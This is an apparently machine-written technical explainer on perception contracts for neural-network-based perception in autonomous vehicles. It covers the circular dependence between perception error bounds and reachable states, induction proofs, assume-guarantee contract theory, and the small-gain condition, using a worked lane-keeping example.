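# Circular dependence between perception contracts and the states a controller reaches

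## What a perception contract is and why it depends on the controller

A perception contract is a specification for the part of an autonomous system that uses sensor data, such as camera images, to estimate where the system is. For each true state of the system, the contract gives the set of estimates that perception may return. That set has to be small enough that a car, drone or aircraft acting on any estimate in it stays safe. Engineers use these contracts to prove the safety of machines whose perception uses neural networks, which are too large and too hard to specify to verify directly. Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) gives the analogy of an imprecise speedometer. A driver who knows the needle is never off by more than 5 miles per hour can avoid speeding by keeping it 5 below the limit.

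A neural network's error depends on where the car goes far more than a speedometer's does. The network may be accurate in the middle of a lane and useless on the hard shoulder, and whether the car ends up there depends on a controller that acts on the network's estimates. Engineers can measure the error only over a limited set of states. They then use the measured bound to prove that the car stays within certain states, but the bound applies only if they measured the error in those states. The proof therefore assumes a bound whose validity depends on the proof's conclusion.

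### The closed loop

Hsieh, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, describe the system as a loop of four components. The state x holds the physical facts about the vehicle, such as its position and heading. A sensor, usually a camera, turns the state into an image, which also depends on the light, the weather and the road surface. A neural network turns the image into a short list of numbers, the estimate y. The controller computes a command u from the estimate, and the dynamics, meaning the physics of the vehicle, determine the next state, from which the camera takes its next image. In symbols, with k counting time steps:

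y(k) = h(x(k), v)

u(k) = g(y(k))

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k))

Here v is the environment and w is disturbances such as gusts of wind. The perception map h combines the sensor and the learned model, and it maps the true state and the environment to the estimate the controller receives. The perception error is the difference between that estimate and the true quantity.

In the lane-keeping car that Hsieh and colleagues analysed, a neural network called LaneNet marks the lane pixels in a colour image of 512 by 256 pixels. A curve-fitting step turns these pixels into lane lines, and a change of perspective turns the lines into two numbers, the car's distance from the lane centre and its angle to the lane. A rule a few lines long uses these numbers to steer the car. The functions g and f are short formulas that are easy to analyse, but the perception map h depends on the camera, the weather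 and the neural network. An engineer can only sample h by putting the car in a known state, taking a picture, and comparing the estimate with the truth.

### Why perception has no specification of its own

The obvious specification for a sorting program is that its output must contain the same items as its input, in order. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, asked what the equivalent would be for a module that distinguishes people from other objects, and doubted that anyone could write it. For a lane detector, the specification would have to define which arrays of pixel values correspond to a car a foot to the left of centre. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, conclude that because no formal statement links images to true positions, no proof can show that the detector gets the positions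 right.

Tools for verifying neural networks exist, but much of the work on them concerns local robustness, the property that a small change to an image's pixels does not change the output much. A network can have this property and still be wrong about the image. Size is also an obstacle. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) note in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* that networks with billions of parameters cannot be formally verified in most realistic cases.

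The requirement on the whole vehicle is much easier to write down. The car's distance from the lane centre must not exceed half the width of the lane. Seshia and colleagues proposed specifying the whole system in this way and leaving the learned component without an exact specification. A perception contract is derived from such a requirement and specifies how wrong the perception map's estimate may be before the car leaves its lane.

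The contract relates the network's estimate to the true state, which is not one of the network's inputs. Mitra and colleagues therefore stress that the contract is not an input-output specification of the network. An engineer can check it only where another source provides the true state, such as a simulator or a test vehicle with precise positioning.

### Reachable sets, invariant sets and the two conditions

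Fix a set of allowed initial states and a set of environments. The reachable set consists of all states that the closed loop can visit from the allowed initial states. An invariant set is a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside it. To check a candidate, one takes each state in the set and confirms that every possible next state is also in the set, which avoids following whole trajectories. An invariant set that contains the initial states also contains the reachable set, so it gives a bound on the reachable set without anyone having to compute it. (Usage varies. Astorga and colleagues call any set that contains the reachable set an invariant, and reserve "inductive invariant" for one that passes the one-step check.)

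A perception contract is a set-valued function M. For each true state x, M(x) is the set of estimates that perception may return. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, state two conditions that M has to meet:

- Conformance: for every state x in a stated region, and every environment under consideration, the real estimate h(x, v) lies in M(x).
- Correctness: the closed loop meets its requirement when M replaces the real perception map, so that at each step the estimate may be any member of M(x).

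The contract system is the loop with M in place of h. The tested region is the set of states where engineers have established conformance. Other papers call it the trusted domain or the safe set.

Conformance and correctness are in tension, and Hsieh and colleagues point to two extremes. If M(x) contains every conceivable estimate, conformance is trivial but correctness is hopeless, since the controller might receive anything. If M(x) contains only what the real network returns, conformance is again trivial, but the contract is as opaque as the network and doesn't help with the proof. A useful contract lies between these extremes, and engineers have to find it from data.

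Correctness is a mathematical statement about f, g and M, so the standard tools of control theory and program verification can prove it. Conformance is tested instead because, as Astorga and colleagues explain, nobody can formally specify which images go with which states.

Hsieh and colleagues introduced M in 2021 and called it an "abstraction". Astorga and colleagues renamed it a perception contract and developed a general theory of it, and Li and colleagues applied it to a landing aircraft and a racing drone. Sayan Mitra of the University of Illinois co-authored all three works.

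A contract can allow different errors in different states. Astorga and colleagues observe that a lane-keeping car can tolerate a larger error in the middle of the lane, with its wheels straight, than at the edge. Actual errors also vary with the state. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) fits error bounds that vary with the state, whereas the bounds in earlier methods varied with time. This gave tighter safety guarantees on a standard control problem in which a car has to climb out of a valley. If a lane-keeping car's test drives stayed near the centre, its actual error is probably largest near the edge of the lane, where it can tolerate the least error, because the images there differ most from those the network was trained on.

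### The circle when the controller is fixed

In verification, the controller is given, and one checks whether the tested region contains the states that the controller reaches. The result depends on the region over which conformance must hold, and definitions in the literature differ on what that region is.

In 2021, Hsieh and colleagues defined an abstraction as an M that covers the real estimate at every state. Such an M would avoid the circularity because it would hold whichever states the controller reached. But nobody can test a camera at every position and heading, and a bound wide enough to cover a car facing the crash barrier would be too wide to prove anything. The main theorem of Astorga and colleagues assumes only that perception meets the contract in every reachable configuration. Li and colleagues likewise assume that the tested region contains the reachable states of the real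 system, and they concede that this "may seem circular". The reachable states depend on the perception map, which is the one part of the loop that nobody can analyse.

They answer that the tested region can be a very crude over-approximation of the reachable set, and that the contract can then prove a much stronger requirement. This is sound, but it needs a region small enough to test and some independent reason to believe that the system stays inside it, such as a limit on how far the vehicle can travel in the time available. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) instead requires both conformance and correctness over the same invariant set.

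Dean, Matni and colleagues encountered the same difficulty in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019), before the term "perception contract" existed. They bounded the perception error near the training data and noted that the bound is useful only if the system stays close to the states it visited in training. A robust controller can keep the system close to those states if perception generalises well.

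An engineer may show that the car stays in the tested region if the error bound holds throughout, and that the bound holds throughout if the car stays in the region. These two results don't prove that the car stays in the region, because both are also true of a car that has left it and whose error has no bound. The proof also needs a starting point and an order in time, or something equivalent.

The circular dependence remains when testing yields a percentage instead of a firm bound. Hsieh and colleagues divided the car's positions and headings into cells, sampled each cell uniformly, and counted how often the actual estimate fell inside M(x). In several cells of their finest grid, it did so more than 90 per cent of the time. They warn against reading this percentage as the probability that the car is safe, because that would require knowing how the sampled states relate to the states the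 car meets. How often the car meets each state depends on the controller. Li and colleagues list the same limitation for their method, whose guarantees make sense only while the distribution of states and environments in use matches the one they sampled.

### The circle when the controller changes

An engineer who is still designing the controller has a harder problem, because changing the controller can invalidate the bound on perception error. A natural procedure is to record perception errors while a first controller drives, compute a bound from them, and then build a more careful controller that leaves a margin of that size. The new controller takes the vehicle along different paths, where the camera records different images and the errors may exceed the bound.

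Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, call this closed-loop distribution shift. In their example, a walking robot that has to avoid furniture sees a chair from an unfamiliar angle after its planned route changes. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, describe the same loop for errors in a learned model of the dynamics. The safety margin determines the controller, the controller's trajectories determine the error, and the engineer estimates the margin from the error. They also give an example of a system that is safe under the controller that collected the data but unsafe under the controller built from those data. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the problem "circular dependence" and addresses it for several agents that share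 a mission.

Whether a bound still holds under a new controller depends on the kind of bound. If tests have established the bound at every state of a region, it holds for any controller that keeps the vehicle inside that region, and the engineer only has to recompute the reachable set. A bound that summarises the old controller's drives, such as "in 95 per cent of drives the error stayed below r", can fail even if the vehicle never enters an unfamiliar state, because the new controller may more often visit the familiar states where the error is largest.

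### A running example

Both forms of the circle already appear in a system with a single number as its state:

x(k+1) = x(k) − 0.5·y(k) + w(k), with y(k) = x(k) + e(x(k)) and |w(k)| ≤ 0.1

Read x as a car's offset from the lane centre, positive to the right. At each step the controller moves the car back by half of the estimated offset, and a disturbance w pushes it by up to 0.1 either way. The perception error is e(x). Engineers have tested the perception map at offsets of up to 1 on both sides and found that

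|e(x)| ≤ 0.1 + 0.4·|x| for |x| ≤ 1.

They know nothing else about the error. The tested region is the interval from −1 to 1, and a car at either end is still in its lane. In the contract, M(x) is the interval that extends 0.1 + 0.4·|x| to each side of x when x is in the tested region. Outside that region, M(x) must be the whole number line, because the tests don't rule out any estimate there.

The perception error is at most 0.1 near the centre and grows towards the edge. At an offset of 1 the error can be as large as 0.5, so the estimate lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The estimate is poor but has the right sign, so the controller steers left, back towards the centre.

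If the car is slightly beyond 1, the camera view includes more of the next lane than any test image did, and the network might fit its curve to that lane's markings. If it does, the estimate places the car left of centre, and the controller steers right, as designed. At the next step the car is further out, the view is even less like the test images, and the estimate may be even worse. The tests don't show whether this would happen.

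Hsieh and colleagues report a physical case of the same kind, a farm robot that drives between rows of corn. Once its heading is more than 30 degrees off, the network's output becomes highly inaccurate and the robot may be unable to recover. They counted such headings as failures, along with offsets above 0.228 metres, at which the robot hits the corn.

When the controller is fixed, the question is whether a car that starts inside the tested region can ever pass 1. During design, the engineer can also choose the factor 0.5. Raising it to 1.5 would make each unit of perception error move the car three times as far. The bound on e(x) would still hold within the tested region, but the car might no longer stay there.

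### Ways of closing the circle

The most direct method is induction over time. The car starts in the tested region, so the bound holds for the first estimate. If the bound guarantees that the next state is also in the region, then the bound holds for the second estimate, and the same reasoning applies to every later one. Miao and colleagues' definition suits this argument because it places both conditions over one invariant set.

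Dean and colleagues compare two rates: how much the system deviates per unit of perception error, and how much the perception error grows per unit of deviation. If the product of the two is below one, the deviation stays bounded. Control engineers call this a small-gain condition. Another method alternates between computing the worst error over a set of states and computing which states the system can reach under that error, until neither changes. The resulting set is a fixed point, meaning that the update maps it to itself.

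All of this requires an error bound. Li and colleagues construct one from test data, and when the safety proof fails, they divide up the initial states and discard difficult environments until the proof succeeds or they find a counterexample. When a firm bound isn't available, conformal prediction offers a statistical one. It uses errors on held-out data to compute a bound that holds for a new sample with a chosen probability. The new sample must be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that the order of the samples doesn't affect their joint probability. Trajectories collected with the controller can meet this condition as long as the controller doesn't change. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) handles such changes for a car among pedestrians who react to how it drives. It enlarges the bound to cover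 the effect of each update. Dixit and colleagues avoid the dependence on the controller by calibrating against the worst error over all the robot's states, in practice a fixed sample of them.

The remaining method is to check while the system is running. The system cannot look up M(x) then because it has no access to the true state x. Miao and colleagues instead invert the contract by inferring the set of states that could have produced the estimate y, and the controller acts on the riskiest state in that set.

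## Induction over time: proving the error bound and the reachable set together

Proposition 1 of Li and colleagues is the theorem that links a perception contract to the real vehicle. Let T be the tested region, R the set of states the requirement allows, and S(k) the set of states the contract system can be in at step k. The proposition assumes conformance over T and correctness, which here means that S(k) lies inside R for every k. It also assumes coverage, meaning that T contains every state the real system can reach. Under these assumptions, the real system never leaves R.

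Coverage is the premise that looks circular, but a crude outer region based on physical limits can satisfy it. In the landing study by Li and colleagues, the reference approach is 2.3 kilometres long and takes 230 seconds at 10 metres per second. An aircraft at that speed stays within 2.3 kilometres of its starting point for that time, regardless of its camera's output. But that region includes positions and headings from which the runway is not visible to the camera, so no useful error bound holds there. Examining the proof more closely shows how to avoid using such a region.

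### The proof line by line

In the notation used here, the proof runs as follows.

1. Pick any environment from the tested set and any allowed initial state, and follow the real system through its states x(0), x(1), x(2) and so on.
2. By correctness, S(k) lies in R for every k. It is therefore enough to show that x(k) is in S(k) at every step.
3. The state x(0) is in S(0), because the real system and the contract system have the same initial states.
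4. By coverage, x(k) is in T for every k. By conformance, the real estimate at x(k) is then in M(x(k)) for every k.
5. Suppose that x(k) is in S(k). The contract system can then also be at x(k), and the real estimate is one of those it may receive there. With that estimate and the same disturbance it moves to x(k+1), so x(k+1) is in S(k+1).

Line 3 is the base case of an induction on k, and line 5 is the inductive step. Together they imply that x(k) is in S(k) for every k.

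Line 4 uses conformance for all tested environments at once. The proof therefore still holds if the light changes during a landing, as long as each lighting condition belongs to the tested set.

### A premise that engineers can check

Coverage enters the proof only in line 4, which places the whole trajectory in T before the induction begins. The induction can manage with less. By the time it reaches step k, it has already established that x(k) is in S(k). If S(k) lies in T, then x(k) is in T too, conformance applies at x(k), and line 5 goes through. So the coverage premise can give way to this one:

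S(k) lies in T for every k.

This statement involves the dynamics, the controller and the contract, but no neural network. Engineers can check it with the same reachability software they use to prove correctness. Li and colleagues used the Python library Verse to compute these sets for the landing aircraft.

The new premise is stronger than the old one. It implies coverage, because the induction keeps the real system inside sets that lie in T. Coverage can also hold without the new premise, because a network that performs better than its contract may keep the car in T even though the worst errors that M allows would take the car out. In that case Proposition 1 still applies, but confirming its premise requires some other argument about where the car goes.

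Checking that S(k) stays in T matters most when M is a formula fitted to data. In the running example, M(x) is the whole number line outside the tested region, so a contract system that left the region could go anywhere, and the correctness proof would fail. Li and colleagues instead fit the centre and radius of M(x) by regression, and the fitted formula can also be evaluated at unsampled states. A contract system could leave T, receive the modest errors that the formula predicts there, and come back without leaving R. The correctness proof would then succeed while relying on extrapolated errors outside T, which the check rules out.

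If T contains all of R, the check is unnecessary, because correctness places S(k) in R and therefore in T. Conformance over the whole requirement region R, together with correctness, therefore proves that the real system is safe, without any assumption about which states it reaches. This is convenient because engineers know R before they design a controller.

R can still be too large to test. For example, a lane-keeping requirement that limits only the offset from the centre also allows a car to be sideways across the lane, where a lane detector is of little use. Limiting the heading as well excludes such states, but the proof must then establish this stronger requirement. Hsieh and colleagues exclude them with a 30-degree limit for their farm robot.

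### The running example

Take the interval from −1 to 1 as both T and R. Substituting the estimate y(k) = x(k) + e(x(k)) into the equation of motion gives

x(k+1) = 0.5·x(k) − 0.5·e(x(k)) + w(k).

If |x(k)| ≤ 1, the tests bound the error by 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. The next offset is then at most

0.5·1 + 0.5·0.5 + 0.1 = 0.85.

A car anywhere in the tested region is therefore within 0.85 of the centre one step later, which is still inside the region. If the car starts with |x(0)| ≤ 1, then at every step |x(k)| ≤ 1 and the perception error is at most 0.5.

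The induction proves the two bounds alternately. The offset at step k bounds the error at step k, and that error bounds the offset at step k+1. At no point does the argument assume either bound for all time in order to derive the other. The network may behave as badly as it likes beyond an offset of 1, because the car never gets there. (Smaller intervals also work, and the fixed-point method finds the smallest.)

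### A true base case

Suppose the car starts outside the region, at an offset of 1.2. The induction step is still true, but it covers only cars inside the region. The tests do not limit the error at 1.2 either. If the network fits its curve to the next lane's markings and the error is −3, the estimate is −1.8. The controller steers right, and the next offset is 1.2 + 0.9 = 2.1.

On the road, the base case is the moment when a driver or another system hands over control. Someone has to show that the car is inside the tested region at that moment. A single camera estimate is not enough, because when the car is outside the region the estimate could be anything, including a position inside it.

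### Conformance at every state

The induction uses conformance at whichever state the car occupies, so one exception can invalidate it. Suppose engineers tested offsets at intervals of 0.1 and missed a narrow band around 0.65 where a reflection causes the network to make an error of −2. A car at 0.65 receives the estimate −1.35, and its next offset is 0.65 + 0.675 = 1.325, which is outside the region.

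A high measured rate of conformance is not enough for the proof to hold. In the landing study, the estimate fell inside the contract for 92.4 per cent of about 40,000 samples. Li and colleagues then simulated 30 landings, all of which met the requirement, but one left the reachable set computed from the contract, which they attributed to incomplete conformance. Along the 30 trajectories, the estimate fell outside the contract at about 1.4 per cent of 30,000 points, an average of about 14 per landing. The aircraft evidently recovered from most of these errors, but the induction does not explain why, because it no longer applies after the first error.

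Perception with memory also complicates the induction. In line 4 of the proof, the estimate depends only on the current state and environment. The racing drone that Li and colleagues studied uses a particle filter, which combines the current image with information from earlier ones. They note that the filter's accuracy may improve over time and depends on the shape of the path, so the same position can produce different errors after different approaches. For the induction to hold, either conformance must cover every history that could lead to the state, or the state must include the filter's memory. Li and colleagues sampled along the reference trajectory, which gives data similar to a normal flight's but does not cover every history.

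### A delay between error and state

The induction moves forward because the error at one step affects the position only at the next. Without that delay it has nothing to start from. Consider a loop described by two equations that hold at the same instant:

x = e and e = x.

If |e| ≤ 1, then |x| ≤ 1, and if |x| ≤ 1, then |e| ≤ 1, yet x = e = 5 also satisfies both equations. Adding a time index does not rule this out, because neither equation connects one step to the next, so both quantities can be 0 at step 0 and 5 at step 1.

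A simplified model can contain a loop with no delay, although a physical car does not because it takes time to move. An engineer might assume that the car settles instantly and calculate its offset directly from the current perception error. If that error also depends on the current offset, the model has no delay between them, and the induction is not valid for it.

### Continuous time

Many models of vehicles use continuous time, in which there is no next step. A prime denotes a rate of change in this pair of equations:

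x1′ = 2√|x2| and x2′ = 2√|x1|, with x1 = x2 = 0 at time zero.

x1 can represent a vehicle's deviation from its path, and x2 the error of an estimator that responds gradually. If x2 is zero up to time t, then x1's rate of change is zero, so x1 also stays at zero up to t. The same holds with x1 and x2 swapped. A careless reader could conclude by induction that both stay at zero forever.

Staying at zero is one solution, but x1 = x2 = t² is another, because its rate of change is 2t, which equals 2√(t²). In this second solution, both quantities leave zero together, and if they are above zero at time t, they were already above zero at t/2, so there is no first violation. An induction over steps works by ruling out a first violation, which here does not prove that the quantities stay at zero.

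Saoud, Girard and Fribourg (2021), in *Assume-guarantee contracts for continuous-time systems*, give a version with a single component whose output feeds back into its own input. Its equation, x′ = √x, has the solution x = t²/4 as well as x = 0. The square root causes the trouble because it is infinitely steep at zero. In the pair of equations above, an error of 0.0001 makes the deviation grow at a rate of 0.02, or 200 times the error, and this ratio grows without limit as the error shrinks.

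### Weak and strong contract satisfaction

To separate the loops that work from those that fail, Saoud and colleagues define two ways a component can satisfy an assume-guarantee contract. Such a contract pairs an assumption about the component's inputs with a guarantee about its state and output.

- Weak satisfaction: if the inputs meet the assumption up to time t, the state and output meet the guarantee up to time t.
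- Strong satisfaction: the output meets the guarantee at time zero whatever the other components do. If the inputs then meet the assumption up to time t, the output meets the guarantee until t + δ, for some δ greater than zero.

Weak satisfaction is enough when components form a chain. The first component takes no input from the others, so its guarantee holds up to t. That guarantee supplies the next component's assumption up to t, and so on down the chain. This argument has no starting point in a loop, because each component's assumption depends on another's guarantee. Each of the square-root components weakly satisfies the contract "assume that the other component's output is zero, guarantee that its own output is zero", but the loop still violates it. Neither component satisfies the contract strongly, because an input that rises above zero just after t immediately moves the output.

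The main theorem of Saoud and colleagues covers networks with loops. Every component must satisfy its contract at least weakly, and each loop must contain at least one component that satisfies its contract strongly. Each component's guarantee must be strict enough to ensure the assumptions of the components it feeds. The guarantees must also have a closure property, meaning that a guarantee that holds at every moment before t also holds at t. *On the Composition of Discrete and Continuous-time Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Invariance* (Saoud, Girard and Fribourg, 2018) had already shown that a chain needs only weak satisfaction, while a feedback loop needs strong satisfaction. The 2021 paper extended this to arbitrary networks and a wider range of guarantees.

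In the perception loop, the car is the natural component to satisfy its contract strongly, because its position depends on past errors. In the running example, if the error is at most 0.5 up to step k, the offset is at most 1 up to step k+1. This extra step serves the same purpose as δ in continuous time. The perception map computes its estimate from the current image, so its error bound holds only as long as the car is in the tested region.

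The closure property is needed because δ may vary. If the extensions last a half, a quarter, an eighth of a second and so on, even infinitely many of them do not get past one second. Closure extends the guarantee to the one-second point itself, and strong satisfaction then extends it beyond that point.

Saoud and colleagues use the no-delay loop x = w, w = x, with the guarantee that x stays strictly between −1 and 1, to show what goes wrong without closure. A continuous input strictly inside those limits stays inside a little longer, so the component satisfies its contract strongly. But any continuous signal that starts at zero is a solution of the loop, including x = t, which meets the guarantee before t = 1 and violates it at t = 1. There is therefore no last moment at which the guarantee holds and from which the induction could extend it.

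Some requirements use strict limits. In *Compositional Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks via Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, Liu, Saoud and colleagues (2022) keep each part of a system strictly inside bounds that narrow over time. They require a single duration δ that works at every moment. The guarantee then holds from 0 to δ, from δ to 2δ and so on, so the proof is again an ordinary induction over time intervals.

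### Sampling, margins and smooth dynamics

Sampling and delay are two ways to obtain strong satisfaction. Saoud and colleagues modify the square-root component so that its output either changes only at fixed sampling times or arrives after a delay. Both modifications eliminate the solution that leaves zero. A camera that takes pictures at intervals, with a controller that holds its command between pictures, has the same structure as the sampled version.

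But sampling also changes how the vehicle moves. Maghenem, Ghanbarpour and Saoud (2022), in *Sufficient Conditions for Robust Safety in Differential Inclusions Using Barrier Functions*, give an example with two state variables:

x1′ = u and x2′ = −x1.

With the command u = x2, updated continuously, the state circles the origin and never leaves the disc of radius 1. If the command is instead held constant between measurements and the state starts at (0, 1), its squared distance from the origin after time t is 1 + t⁴/4, so it leaves the disc at once, however short the sampling interval. The command u = −x1 + x2 drives the state inwards everywhere on the boundary of a certain ellipse, and with sufficiently frequent measurements the state stays inside that ellipse. A set that is invariant under continuous control may not be invariant under sampled control, so the induction step has to use the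 sampled dynamics.

A discrete-time proof also checks positions only at the sampling times. A car could cross the lane marking after one picture and return before the next. The perception bound would still hold, since the camera took no picture outside the tested region, but the car would have violated the lane requirement. A proof for a real car must also bound the motion between samples.

Safety margins can also give strong satisfaction. Suppose a component's inputs vary continuously, its output starts within the guarantee, and it meets the guarantee even when the inputs exceed the assumption by some ε. Then it satisfies the original contract strongly, because an input that meets the assumption up to time t takes some time to exceed it by ε, and that time serves as δ.

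Saoud and colleagues also show that slack in the guarantee can serve the same purpose, using the component x′ = √w − x. Suppose x starts at 0 and the input w stays between 0 and 4. Then √w is at most 2, so x cannot rise above 2. When the output is fed back as the input, the assumption allows values up to 4, but the guarantee limits them to 2. This gap, which the contract requiring exactly zero lacked, is enough to prove that the guarantee holds for the feedback loop. The component still contains a square root, and the loop still has solutions that leave zero, but they stay within the guarantee.

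In *Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties*, Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud (2024) extend the theory to systems that combine continuous motion with sudden jumps. They show that weak satisfaction again fails in feedback, using a component with a cube root in place of the square root. Their strong satisfaction requires the guarantee to hold a little longer if the system is moving continuously, or through the next jump if it is about to jump. This suffices for a feedback loop if the set of guaranteed outputs is closed.

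When the output can jump, Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud need a margin larger than its biggest jump to turn weak satisfaction into strong by relaxing the guarantee. A lane detector that switches from one lane line to another may shift its estimate by the width of a lane, and a contract with that much slack would be useless. The car's position does not jump, which is another reason to rely on the vehicle for strong satisfaction.

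Weak satisfaction is enough for many physical models. If the dynamics and the output are Lipschitz, meaning that a change in the input changes the result by at most a fixed multiple of that change, then the square-root solutions cannot arise. Saoud and colleagues prove that, under this condition, weak satisfaction suffices for loops whose contracts require signals to stay inside fixed sets. Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud prove a similar result for systems with jumps. Their test requires that, for every input the assumption allows, jumps from a candidate set land in it and continuous motion at its boundary does not point outwards.

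In one of their examples, the assumption and the guarantee are the same set, so there is no margin. The system is x′ = −2x − 2w, where the input w lies between −b and b. At x = b the rate of change is −2b − 2w, which is at most zero, so x cannot pass b, and the same reasoning applies at −b. The interval from −b to b is therefore safe. When the output feeds back as the input, the equation becomes x′ = −4x and the state moves towards zero.

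The Lipschitz condition may not hold when the loop includes a camera, because a detector that classifies each pixel as lane marking or not can change its output abruptly when the image changes slightly. A sampled model of the loop, with induction from one image to the next, does not need the condition.

### Circular rules in computer science

Computer scientists met the same circular dependence when verifying programs with several interacting processes. In 1981, Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy published a rule for processes that exchange messages, which required each process to keep its guarantee for one more message than its assumption covered. In the 1990s, Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport generalised the idea to specifications in temporal logic, a language for describing how a system behaves over time. Their rule requires a component's guarantee to hold at least one step longer than its assumption.

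Kenneth McMillan worked on hardware circuits in which some signals respond within a single clock cycle. In his system, the proof of a property may freely assume other properties at earlier times. It may also assume some of them at the current time, as long as these same-time assumptions do not form a cycle. This rule excludes the loop x = e, e = x but allows the loop in the running example.

One-step rules of this kind suit safety properties, which are violated at a definite moment if they are violated at all. They do not carry over directly to guarantees that something will eventually happen. Suppose two processes are each guaranteed to send a message eventually if the other does. If neither ever sends one, both guarantees still hold, and neither is broken at any particular moment. McMillan also developed a rule for properties of this type, with further conditions. The induction in the running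 example proves that the car always stays in its lane, but proving that it eventually returns to the centre would need a different argument.

### What sound and complete mean here

Maier, in *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete* (2003), begins with the bare rule, without any condition about time:

- Component 1 guarantees p1 if p2 holds.
- Component 2 guarantees p2 if p1 holds.
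- Therefore the two components together guarantee p1 and p2.

This rule is invalid. If both components allow every possible behaviour, and p1 and p2 are the same property p, each premise reduces to "p holds if p holds", which is true, but the conclusion is false. Valid versions of the rule add a side condition, such as a delay. Maier's *A Set-Theoretic Framework for Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2001) gives a general circular rule with one such condition. To justify a rule for a new kind of system, one only has to check that condition, without repeating the argument about circularity.

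The impossibility result depends on the exact meaning of three terms:

- A rule is sound if the conclusion is true whenever the premises and the side condition are true.
- A rule is complete if the side condition is true whenever the premises and the conclusion are true, so that it never excludes a valid case.
- A rule is compositional if one can check the premises and the side condition by examining each component separately.

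Maier proves that no circular rule has all three properties, provided that the setting contains enough different components. The main part of the proof is a counting argument about a large collection of components that all allow the same core behaviours, while each also allows some extra behaviours of its own. A pair of components can do only what both allow, so two different ones together are limited to the core behaviours. Let p1 and p2 both be the property "only core behaviours occur". The premises are true for any pair, but the conclusion is true exactly when the two components differ. A sound and complete side condition must therefore also be true exactly when they differ.

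A compositional side condition consists of a fixed number of tests, each applied to one component. Ten yes-or-no tests have 1,024 possible combinations of results, so among 1,025 components at least two, A and B, have the same results. The side condition then has the same value for the pair A and B as for the pair B and B. It should be true for the first pair and false for the second, so it is wrong about one of them.

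The delay condition in the perception proof is sound, and an engineer can check it from the vehicle alone, so it must exclude some valid cases. One is the loop x = 0.5·e, e = 0.5·x. Its only solution is x = e = 0, so both quantities stay within 1, but the induction does not apply because the loop has no delay. Proving this loop safe requires considering both factors of 0.5 together, as a small-gain condition does.

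Namjoshi and Trefler (2010) use *completeness* in another sense, calling a rule incomplete if some true property has no proof that uses only that rule. They found that several circular rules are incomplete and constructed one that is both sound and complete. Their rule lets the person writing the proof choose auxiliary assertions, which are extra statements about the interface between the components. This does not contradict Maier, who defines completeness for a rule applied to properties that are already fixed. For perception contracts, the corresponding choice is the region on which to run the induction. If the induction fails on one region, the car may still be safe, and the induction may succeed on another.

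### Inductive invariants for separate components

Program verification usually expresses an induction over time as an inductive invariant, a formula that is true in every initial state, stays true at every step and implies the safety property. In the running example, |x| ≤ 1 is such a formula.

A suitable formula is hard to find in large systems because it has to remain true after every possible step of every component. In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Dardik and Kang (2025) divide the system into components, give each one an assume-guarantee contract, and search for a local invariant that proves each contract. Each local invariant has to remain true only after steps of its own component, under that component's assumption. The conjunction of the local invariants is then an inductive invariant of the whole system. Dardik and Kang describe this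 as the first divide-and-conquer method for the problem.

Dardik and Kang tested their method on two protocols for distributed databases. One was two-phase commit, in which a manager collects votes from several machines and no two machines may disagree on whether a transaction went through. The other was an industrial protocol used at the database company MongoDB. No existing automatic method could handle this protocol, but they found an invariant for it semi-automatically.

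The claim about a perception loop similarly splits into two bounds, |x| ≤ 1 on the vehicle's state and |e| ≤ 0.5 on the perception map's error. Software can search for the bound on x because the equations of motion are available, but the bound on e still has to come from tests.

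## Error that grows with distance from the training data: the small-gain condition

The induction in the previous section starts from a region where an error bound already holds, whereas Dean and colleagues start from individual training points and assume only that the perception error grows at a limited rate as the vehicle moves away from them. A short calculation gives the small-gain condition, under which both the error and the distance from the training points stay bounded.

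The vehicle has known linear dynamics, and its controller computes each command as a linear function of the estimates received so far. The perception map estimates part of the state, such as the position. When a distance or an error has several coordinates, its size is the size of the largest one.

### Two bounds that depend on each other

A training point x_d is a state for which engineers have both an image and the true position. Let R0 be the largest perception error at any training point. Dean and colleagues assume that, within a distance r of a training point, the error differs from its value at that point by at most S times the distance. Any state x in that range then satisfies

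|e(x)| ≤ R0 + S·|x − x_d|.

(Here S is a slope, unrelated to the sets S(k) in the previous section.) They call such an error slope-bounded. This condition is weaker than Lipschitz continuity because the error may jump between two neighbouring states, as long as neither value is too far from the value at the training point.

The other bound comes from the dynamics. In a linear loop, the state is the sum of the effects of past disturbances and the effects of past perception errors. Let d be the nominal deviation, the furthest the vehicle would get from the training points if perception were perfect. Let G be the gain, which here is the largest deviation that perception errors of size at most 1 can cause, whatever their order and signs. If the error never exceeds E, the distance D from the training points satisfies

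D ≤ d + G·E.

Dean and colleagues call these two results "closeness implies generalization" and "generalization implies closeness". Combining them gives

D ≤ d + G·R0 + G·S·D.

The product G·S describes what happens to a deviation that goes once round the loop. An extra metre of deviation adds up to S metres to the error, which adds up to G·S metres to the deviation. If G·S is below one, each round adds less than the one before, and solving for D gives

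D ≤ (d + G·R0) / (1 − G·S).

The right-hand side is the radius of a tube around the training points in which the vehicle stays. The slope bound holds only up to distance r, so the radius must not exceed r. Solving that requirement for G gives the small-gain condition of Dean and colleagues:

G ≤ (1 − d/r) / (S + R0/r).

A steep slope, large training errors, a small r or a plan that strays far from the data all lower the gain that the condition allows. Inside the tube, the error is at most R0 + S·D, which works out as

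E ≤ (R0 + S·d) / (1 − G·S).

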